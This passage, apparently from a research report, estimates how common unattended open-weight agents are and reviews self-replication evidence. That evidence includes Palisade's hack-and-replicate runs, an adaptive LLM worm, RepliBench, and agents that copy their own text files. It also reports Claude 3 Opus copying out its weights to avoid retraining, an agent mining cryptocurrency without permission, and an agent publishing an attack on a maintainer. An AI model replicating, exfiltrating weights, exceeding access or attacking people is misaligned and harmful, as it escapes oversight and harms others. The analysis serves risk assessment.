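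Even these figures depend on people noticing every attack and knowing which model the attacker used. Attackers need time to prepare, and some intrusions go unnoticed for months. Few victims can tell whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one. A nationwide power cut would be hard to miss, so a lack of reported attacks is better evidence against the most dramatic predictions than against a steady increase in theft and spying.

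### From hackers to unattended agents

The dispute over Mythos and GLM-5.3 is about people who use a model to attack others, but some of the evidence also applies to an agent acting alone. An agent that can break into computers has more ways to escape the environment its owner put it in, and more places to go. If the ability to self-replicate spreads as hacking ability did, a comparable open-weight model may be released less than five months after the first closed model that can self-replicate.

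The evidence about safeguards does not carry over in the same way, because GLM-5.3's readiness to help an attacker does not show what it would do if a hobbyist left it running. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI did study and try to prevent one kind of misconduct by the model itself. This was reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to earn rewards in training without properly doing the task. A model that cheats on its tasks may also ignore its owner's limits, but someone would have to test that directly.

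A quiet period after a release is weaker evidence about autonomy risks than about misuse. Criminals have a reason to try a new model as soon as they can get it, while careless owners leave agents unattended for longer as they gradually come to trust them. The first 40 days therefore include little of the unattended operation that would matter most.

The rule of three also applies to tests before release. The invented model in the earlier example tried to copy itself about once in every thousand days of ordinary work. If an evaluator ran 30 copies of it unattended for six weeks, they would work for 1,260 days in total, and the chance that none of them tried to copy itself would be about 28%. An evaluator who saw no attempts could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one attempt in 420 days. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000 days, the evaluator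 would need 72 copies to run for six weeks without an attempt. Showing that it was below one in 100,000 days would take more than 7,000 copies.

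## Who runs open-weight models and how closely they watch them

People already run open-weight models on so many machines that even 7,000 test copies would be few by comparison. Nobody keeps a register of these users, so researchers study them indirectly, through billing records, download counts and internet scans. These sources often show which model someone uses, but hardly ever whether anyone is monitoring it.

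### Use through hosting services

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. They pay a company to run the weights, often through OpenRouter, which passes requests to more than 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), concentrating on the 13 months to November 2025. By the end of that period, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. The weekly share handled by Chinese developers' open-weight models had grown from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Open-weight models have since overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter.

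Agents account for much of this use. Dataconomy reports that they generate more than half of the output tokens on OpenRouter. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, said that Chinese open-weight models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms".

Token counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one agent working overnight can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking questions. Aubakirova and colleagues could not see the text of requests. They knew the time, the model, the billing country and whether a request used tools, but not whether it came from a person or from an agent that had been running unattended for days. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and they call the data representative, but it leaves out models that people run on their own hardware, such as a hospital's servers or a hobbyist's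 graphics card.

A hosting company can cut off an agent that goes wrong, but the records don't show how often hosting companies look for one.

### Downloads and altered copies

Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times as large as others, so a download may be of a model with little ability or of one that can work for hours. Download counts also don't show how many users a model has, because a company whose servers download a new copy at every restart can add thousands, while someone who runs one copy for a year adds one.

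*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how cybercriminals use models altered to remove refusals, identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total, but downloads were uneven, and even the tenth most popular model had about 2.6 million.

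In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs examined altered models on Hugging Face, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. Its researchers searched for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, followed 15 prolific publishers, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. They counted 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. After Hugging Face removed one of those accounts, copies of the models it had distributed remained available elsewhere.

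Altering a model has also become much easier. Before November 2025, removing a model's refusals required understanding its internal workings. A free program called Heretic then reduced the job to a single command. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 altered originals a month before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that someone who modifies a model is an expert.

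These counts are approximate because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, one set of weights can appear in several repositories, and private copies are not included. The altered models are also mostly weak. The most common size was 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and the strongest open-weight models are hundreds of times larger.

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. Of these programs, 37% were chatbots, and the researchers classed 25% as explicitly malicious. This is evidence of human misuse, but the number of altered models is a poor guide to the number of unwatched agents, because someone who wants a chatbot that never refuses may still read everything it writes.

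### Servers open to the internet

Internet scans give more direct evidence about the machines that run these models. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default, only that computer can reach the model, but changing one setting opens it to anyone on the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, and Censys, an internet-scanning company, found 175,108 such exposed machines in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported the results that January. A little over 30% of the machines were in China, and the United States, Germany and France were among the other leading countries.

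The total overstates how many machines were running at once. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the sightings. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted about 21,100 on a single day in September 2025. The total may also include some machines more than once, because home internet addresses change.

About 48% of the machines reported support for tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. This may not mean that their owners had set them up to act, as SentinelLABS infers, because a model can support tools without anyone having connected any. At least 201 machines had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training, but the researchers could read only the instructions that a server disclosed.

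The exposed models were mostly small. The most common size, found on 26% of machines, was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and owners usually compressed the models to save memory. About 5,000 machines, or about 3% of the total, were both more capable and consistently available, online 87% of the time on average. This group is the scan's closest approximation to a count of capable deployments.

Leaving a server open is careless, but it doesn't prove that the owner ignores what the model does. The scan also missed every owner who kept Ollama's default setting, including any who left an agent running for weeks behind a home router. A stranger who finds an open server can use it for free, so the person who set it up may not be the one deciding what the model does. SentinelLABS could not classify the network of 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, which would make it hard to find anyone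 responsible for them.

### What the strongest models need

The memory a model's weights take up, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. The table assumes compression to four bits per parameter. Running a model takes some additional memory, and running it for many users takes much more.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights at four bits |
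|---|---|---|
| Typical altered model | 8 billion | 4 GB |
| Upper end of the commonest size on exposed servers | 14 billion | 7 GB |
| Step 5 Preview | 604 billion | 302 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 374 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |

A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, ample for the two small models. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 18 H100s, which have 80 GB each. Moonshot AI released those weights on 27 July 2026 (Ferreira, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3*). Deploying the model at scale takes serious hardware (Martindale, 2026, *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*). Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

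The limit is less firm for models just below the top. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test in which Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a single RTX 4090. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the computer can keep most of them in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than GPU memory. The machine still needed a lot of ordinary memory, but a determined hobbyist could buy one.

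Renting access to a hosted model removes almost all of the hardware barrier. Dataconomy gives the price of MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model popular in early 2026, as $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.10 per million written. An agent that read 10 million tokens a day and wrote 1 million would cost $4.10 a day, or about $170 for six weeks. By Lambert's guess, running an open equivalent of Claude Mythos on one's own processors would cost $420,000 over the same period. Hardware therefore limits who can run a strong model outside anyone else's control, but people without that hardware can still rent a model and leave it running.

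### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent program whose security lapses were described earlier, made this easy. It spread rapidly from late January 2026. The user installs it on a computer and sends it instructions through a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* lists features that include managing files, browsing the web, running commands on the computer, remembering earlier work and operating around the clock. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examined the code from February, found that OpenClaw had broad powers over the machine it ran on.

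The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that within weeks OpenClaw was the most popular software project on GitHub, where people had made 51,000 copies of its code, though a copy of the code is not a running agent. *ASTELD* (2026), a system for classifying agents, cites checks in late March that found more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, including more than 15,000 that attackers could take over directly through known flaws. OpenClaw was designed as a private assistant on the owner's own device, but owners exposed it by misconfiguring it, by putting it on rented servers, or on purpose.

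These figures are good evidence that many people give agents broad access without taking basic precautions, but weaker evidence about how closely they supervise them. OpenClaw reports to its owner through the messaging services the owner already uses all day, and some owners probably read everything. But the program appeals to people because it works while they do something else. *Personality Self-Replicators* also cites a safety audit of 34 test cases in which most failures followed vague instructions, open-ended goals or innocent-looking prompts that bypassed the model's safeguards. An owner who tells an agent to earn some money and then goes to bed is giving it an open-ended goal without supervising it.

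Nobody has counted how many OpenClaw agents use open-weight models. The nearest measure is OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page, which ranks the models that OpenClaw users chose over a month in late 2026. The top ten processed about 8.5 trillion tokens. Models whose weights are now public accounted for at least 82% of those tokens, or 98% if MiniMax M3.1 Flash is also open. The only clearly closed model in the top ten, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, ranked tenth.

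The most popular model, Step 5 Preview, processed 3 trillion tokens in the month but had fewer than 300 downloads on Hugging Face. StepFun had probably only just published the weights. If so, most of that use came through a hosting service before anyone could download them. Without Step 5 Preview, the share of tokens that certainly went to open-weight models falls to 46%.

The ranking also leaves out OpenClaw users who buy access directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, which overstates the popularity of open-weight models, and those who run a model on their own machine, which understates it. It still shows that open-weight models do a large share of OpenClaw's work, but most of the agents behind these figures depend on a company that could stop them.

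### Agents whose owners were not watching

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a person to be responsible for each contribution. The agent then researched his background and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

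The owner later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The owner said they had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it appeared. The owner had supervised it mostly through very short replies, often telling it to deal with things itself. Its personality file, a text file of standing instructions, told it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. The agent kept running for days after the post.

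Nobody can verify the owner's anonymous account, and an owner who had ordered the attack would have a reason to deny it. If it is true, the owner was careless rather than malicious. They had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected their own data, and had switched between models from several companies, so that no single provider could follow everything it did. A deployer can evidently have some technical skill and still supervise an agent very little. The harm was limited to one man's reputation, and because the agent used a mixture of models, the case is weak evidence about open-weight models in particular.

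Other people remove the limits on purpose. In 2023, the developer of ChaosGPT told an agent to destroy humanity. He was watching it, since he published videos of what it did. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a more recent project, Automaton, whose creator wanted to build self-copying agents and release them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried and failed to talk him out of it. These two examples show that such people exist, but not how many there are.

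### Careless, capable or both

Unmonitored deployment is probably common. Hundreds of thousands of people have given an agent wide access to a computer, and many of them left it open to strangers. Most of them probably don't read its logs every day. This is an inference, because the scans recorded how people configured their machines, not how often they checked them.

Whether capable, unmonitored deployment is common depends on whether "capable" describes the model or the person. Careless owners can now rent strong open-weight models for a few dollars a day, and OpenClaw's token figures suggest that many do. Strong models with inattentive owners are therefore probably common, although a hosting company could usually intervene. Strong models on private hardware, where only the owner can stop them, must be much rarer because of the cost.

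The worst-case default assumes a highly skilled, well-funded deployer who doesn't monitor the model. None of the scans or counts identifies a group of such deployers. The owner of MJ Rathbun had some skill but no apparent wealth. Well-funded organisations might be running unmonitored agents in private, where no scan would find them, so the lack of evidence is a weak reason to think they don't exist, though it is a better reason not to assume there are many of them.

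Researchers most need to know how often people leave agents unattended when those agents run on the strongest open-weight models. They already have rough figures for how many people use such models, but the share who leave their agents unattended could be 1% or 50%, and estimates of risk would change accordingly. With users' consent, OpenClaw's developers could measure this without reading what agents write. The program could report which model an agent uses, whether it can spend money, whether anyone set a spending limit, and the longest time it worked without a message from a person.

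A random sample of 1,000 installations would give the share left unattended for more than a day to within about three percentage points. Finding the rarest and most dangerous cases, such as a strong model with access to money whose owner has been absent for a month, would take a far larger sample. People who agree to take part are probably more careful than those who refuse, so the result would be a lower bound. Hosting companies could check the result against their own records by counting the accounts that send requests with tools day and night for weeks and noting which models they use.

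## What open-weight agents can do when left unattended

An agent left running for weeks does harm only if it is able to and tries to. Researchers have studied the ability much more than the inclination, mostly by testing autonomous replication. In these tests the researchers act as the deployer and decide what the agent can access, what to tell it and when to stop it, so each result applies to deployers who make similar choices.

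### Palisade's experiment

The most complete test comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into another machine, install a model there along with the software that runs it as an agent, and start the copy. Each run used two separate environments on a server with data-centre processors, one for the agent and one for a website the researchers had built with a single, easy flaw. The agent got one prompt, which named the target, and could then run any command without approval. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

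The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments, varying the wording of the prompt and the type of flaw. The table covers runs against the first target.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
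| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Palisade's headline rates exclude refusals. This is reasonable if the deployer has downloaded a version that no longer refuses, but it overstates what the original model would do. The samples are also small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and about 10% to 33% for the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so the smaller model may not be better.

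The closed models could not copy their own weights, which stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81% figure measures how well a strong hosted model can install another developer's open weights. Air and colleagues treat it as a guide to what open-weight models may soon be able to do. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were released only nine months apart.

Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not in the table, took full control of the target in all 37 runs where it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control in 30 of 47 runs, but then mostly failed to hand the job to a second agent or to find the model files. Better software might fix such failures. Air and colleagues had not tuned the software for these models or retrained the models.

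They also tested whether copies could spread further. Starting from copies that earlier agents had set up, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first prompt. If each step had the 33% success rate of the first experiment, all three would succeed about 4% of the time, so the demonstration is better evidence that such a chain is possible than that it is likely.

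The deployer in Palisade's experiment is malicious but neither rich nor especially skilled. Renting one or two suitable processors costs between $1 and $8 an hour, and the software is free. In contrast, OpenAI assumed an adversary for gpt-oss with a budget in the millions of dollars. However, Palisade's environment was about as permissive as possible.

### Easy targets and large files

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets lacked defences that real systems have, such as firewalls and intrusion detection. The targets also stored login details where real websites seldom keep them. Because the prompt named the target, the agent did not have to search the internet for a machine that was both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such a machine is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

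Outside experts made similar objections. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He and other experts also pointed out that moving a large model across a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. The files for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, total about 119 GB.

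The objection about easy targets is strong, so the success rates cannot be read as forecasts. The objection about file size is weaker. An agent can copy itself only to machines with powerful processors, and as Air and colleagues note, people who run AI on such machines routinely move large models. In some runs the agent also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it. It could do this only because the weights were public.

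The experiment is also already dated, because the more capable GLM-5.3 became public less than four months later.

### Earlier tests of separate steps

Palisade combined steps that earlier researchers had tested separately or skipped. According to *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a summary of work that a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024, agents using the open-weight models Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen 2.5-72B copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. In a follow-up, a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time. Air and colleagues point out that it had direct access to the target and did not need to break in. The assumed deployer had in effect given the agent a second computer. An owner could easily do this by accident, for example by leaving an agent with the password to a cloud account.

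RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides replication into 20 kinds of task. They include passing the identity checks of a financial service and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two closed models had passed 60%. AISI also reported the best score at each stage for the third quarter of 2025:

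| Stage | Best score |
|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | 80% |
| Obtain computing power | 84% |
| Install a copy | 46% |
| Keep access to the machine | 70% |

If one model had all four scores and the stages were independent, it would complete the sequence about 22% of the time. Publishing the weights removes the first stage, which raises the figure to 27%. Publication probably makes a larger difference in practice, because AISI's tasks are simplified and a leading company's data centre is much better guarded than a test server. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told to.

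### Malware that runs on its victims' machines

A month after Palisade's study, researchers from Toronto, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow reported building a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by repairing particular flaws. This one used an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine, and could run the model on processors it had captured. The researchers told it to take over as many machines as possible, so this is a case of human misuse in which the agent carries out every step after launch.

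Researchers released an agent 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines that included servers, workstations and small connected devices. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines (70%) and started copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). Only 44% of individual attempts to take control succeeded, but other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed. The success rate of a single attempt can therefore understate what an agent can do in a week if nobody stops it.

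The conditions again favoured the attacker. Every machine had at least one flaw, and none had active defences. Any machine could also reach any other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, much longer than traditional worms. The researchers gave the worm no means of hiding, so defenders could have recognised its activity, though a criminal's version might be harder to spot.

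The evidence that the worm can sustain itself is less direct. In the main runs, the copies used a shared pool of processors that Guan and colleagues provided. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a captured processor in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers have not shown a worm running for a week entirely on computing power it had taken.

The model dates from 2025, was used unaltered, and fits on a single data-centre processor. Researchers had dismissed models of this size as too weak for such work, and most of the improvement came from the elaborate software that Guan and colleagues built around it. A developer that had tested the weights with ordinary agent software would have missed this capability, even after malicious fine-tuning. The deployer here is an expert programmer with modest hardware. A less skilled person could run such software once it exists, which is one reason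 Guan and colleagues are withholding theirs.

The worm also changed its own code several times after failed attempts, although nobody had told it to. The researchers therefore enforced its isolation using only safeguards outside its reach. A hobbyist who puts the off switch on the same machine as the agent has no such protection.

Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful at roughly the point where models can replicate and adapt without help. The worm has done this, but only on an undefended network. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. Those agents would also need careful supervision.

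### Smaller models on household devices

Few machines can run a copy that needs a data-centre processor. In October 2026 Anthropic reported experiments on much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and Android television boxes. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but still made mistakes when combining them.

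Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole self-replication process, but in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Anthropic expected small models to reach the same level by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate. It also expected copies on devices outside data centers to spread slowly, taking days to double in number, and had found no fully uncontrolled replicator in the real world.

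In Palisade's May test, Qwen3.6-27B had completed the process despite having fewer than 30 billion parameters. The results are compatible, because Palisade supplied a data-centre processor and named an easy target. Conclusions about "small models" therefore depend heavily on the starting conditions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in such warnings, but Air and colleagues note that in 2026 it dropped autonomous replication from its list of abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards.

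### Agents that consist of text files

*Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026), by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, argues that an agent may not have to copy a model to reproduce. About 50 KB of text files, including a personality file, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The rest of the program is free to download, and the model can stay with whichever company hosts it. The agent only has to copy those text files to another server and start the program there. The files are more than two million times smaller than the model in Palisade's experiment, so objections about large transfers don't apply.

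An agent using a closed model such as Claude or GPT could also replicate in this way, so withholding a model's weights would not prevent it. Open weights make the copies harder to stop. The company hosting a closed model can refuse to serve them, which disables every copy that depends on that model. If the copies can switch to an open-weight model, no single refusal is enough, because many companies may offer the model and some people will run it privately. Server companies and payment services can still cut the copies off.

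Eggsyntax expects damage more like that from a computer virus than from an AI takeover, mainly scams, spam and wasted computing power. Viruses can persist, though. Police in eight countries acted together against the Emotet malware in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year.

Selection could also make the problem worse. Agents edit their own files, so copies will differ. If some versions copy themselves more often, they will become more common, even if no owner or developer wanted this. An evaluator who found that the original agent rarely tried to copy itself could then underestimate how often its descendants try. This is still a prediction, since nobody has documented such a population.

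### Ability and inclination

Palisade's agents and the worm were following instructions. Neither study included a comparison agent with the same access but an ordinary task, so the results don't show how often a careless owner's agent would try to replicate.

There is less evidence about what agents are inclined to do, and most of it comes from staged situations. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process keeps shutting parts of it down. Copying itself may then be a sensible way to do the job, though an owner who was pleased at first might become alarmed if the agent made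 dozens of copies.

In another study that Air and colleagues cite, Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, it copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. Live Science mentions a less staged case from December 2025, when researchers linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, using computing power it had not been given. There was no report of the agent copying itself.

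As of the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. By the rule of three, this is evidence against frequent attempts but does not rule out rare ones. The finding also comes from tests rather than from agents doing ordinary work for weeks.

Refusals are the only evidence in Palisade's data of what the models are inclined to do, and they varied widely between targets. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. An evaluator could not base a safety argument on these refusals, even for a deployer who runs the original weights.

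*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies that covered it had conflicting results. The review includes only systems available up to mid-2025, which predate the models that did best in Palisade's tests. The newer experiments greatly strengthen the evidence that agents can replicate but hardly change the evidence on whether they will try.

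### From access to lasting harm

For replication to cause lasting harm, a deployer has to give an agent enough access, and the agent has to try to copy itself. It must then succeed against real defences, pay for or take computing power, and survive the response. The chance of all this is a product:

P(lasting harm) = P(access) × P(attempt) × P(success) × P(computing power) × P(survival)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Multiplying average rates would be wrong, because an agent that can get past real defences is probably also better at staying hidden.

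| Step | Worst-case default | What experiments measure | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer grants access | Sets it to 1 | Nothing, because researchers grant it | How many owners do so, beyond rough counts |
| Agent makes the attempt | Sets it to 1, because the deployer can order it or train for it | Refusals, and attempts in staged situations | The rate during ordinary unattended work |
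| It succeeds against real defences | Leaves it to testing, or sets it near 1 if skill is unlimited | Success against easy targets | Success on monitored networks, and finding targets at all |
| It pays for or takes computing power | Sets it to 1 at first, because the deployer has money | Simplified purchases, and installation on captured processors | Whether copies can support themselves |
| It survives a response | Assumes that the owner does nothing | How fast copies spread when nobody responds | How quickly anyone else finds and removes them |

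Suppose that a careless owner has a 10% chance of granting enough access, that the agent then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying, and that the last three steps have chances of 10%, 20% and 5%. The result is 1 in 10 million for each deployment. A worst-case deployer grants the access, orders the attempt and pays for the processors, so those three steps become certain and the result rises to 1 in 200. The model and its measured success rate are the same in both cases, but the second figure is 50,000 times the first. Ten worst-case deployers would then cause as many expected incidents as 500,000 careless ones. (All these figures are invented.)

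Some research outside AI laboratories has examined the payment step. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) tested software that rents servers for copies of itself. The tests used replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace, and the only control over the agents was a set of economic settings that each copy inherited. The tests are evidence that software can automate the purchases, but not that a language model with no owner would earn enough to pay for them. Running one copy of Qwen3.6-27B on a rented processor at $1 to $2 an hour would cost roughly $700 to $1,500 a month.

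Survival is harder to study. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes in tests by Air and colleagues, who compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. Even if the number of copies doubled only every three days, there would be about ten after 10 days. But a model running on someone's processors may slow the machine enough for its owner to notice it sooner than they would notice a human intruder.

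Researchers cannot responsibly release a replicating agent onto the internet to find out whether it would survive. Uuk and colleagues think this may limit how realistic the evidence on the most dangerous abilities can ever be. In the invented example, a survival chance of 0.05% instead of 5% would make both the careless and the worst-case deployer a hundred times less dangerous, and no experiment so far can distinguish between the two figures.
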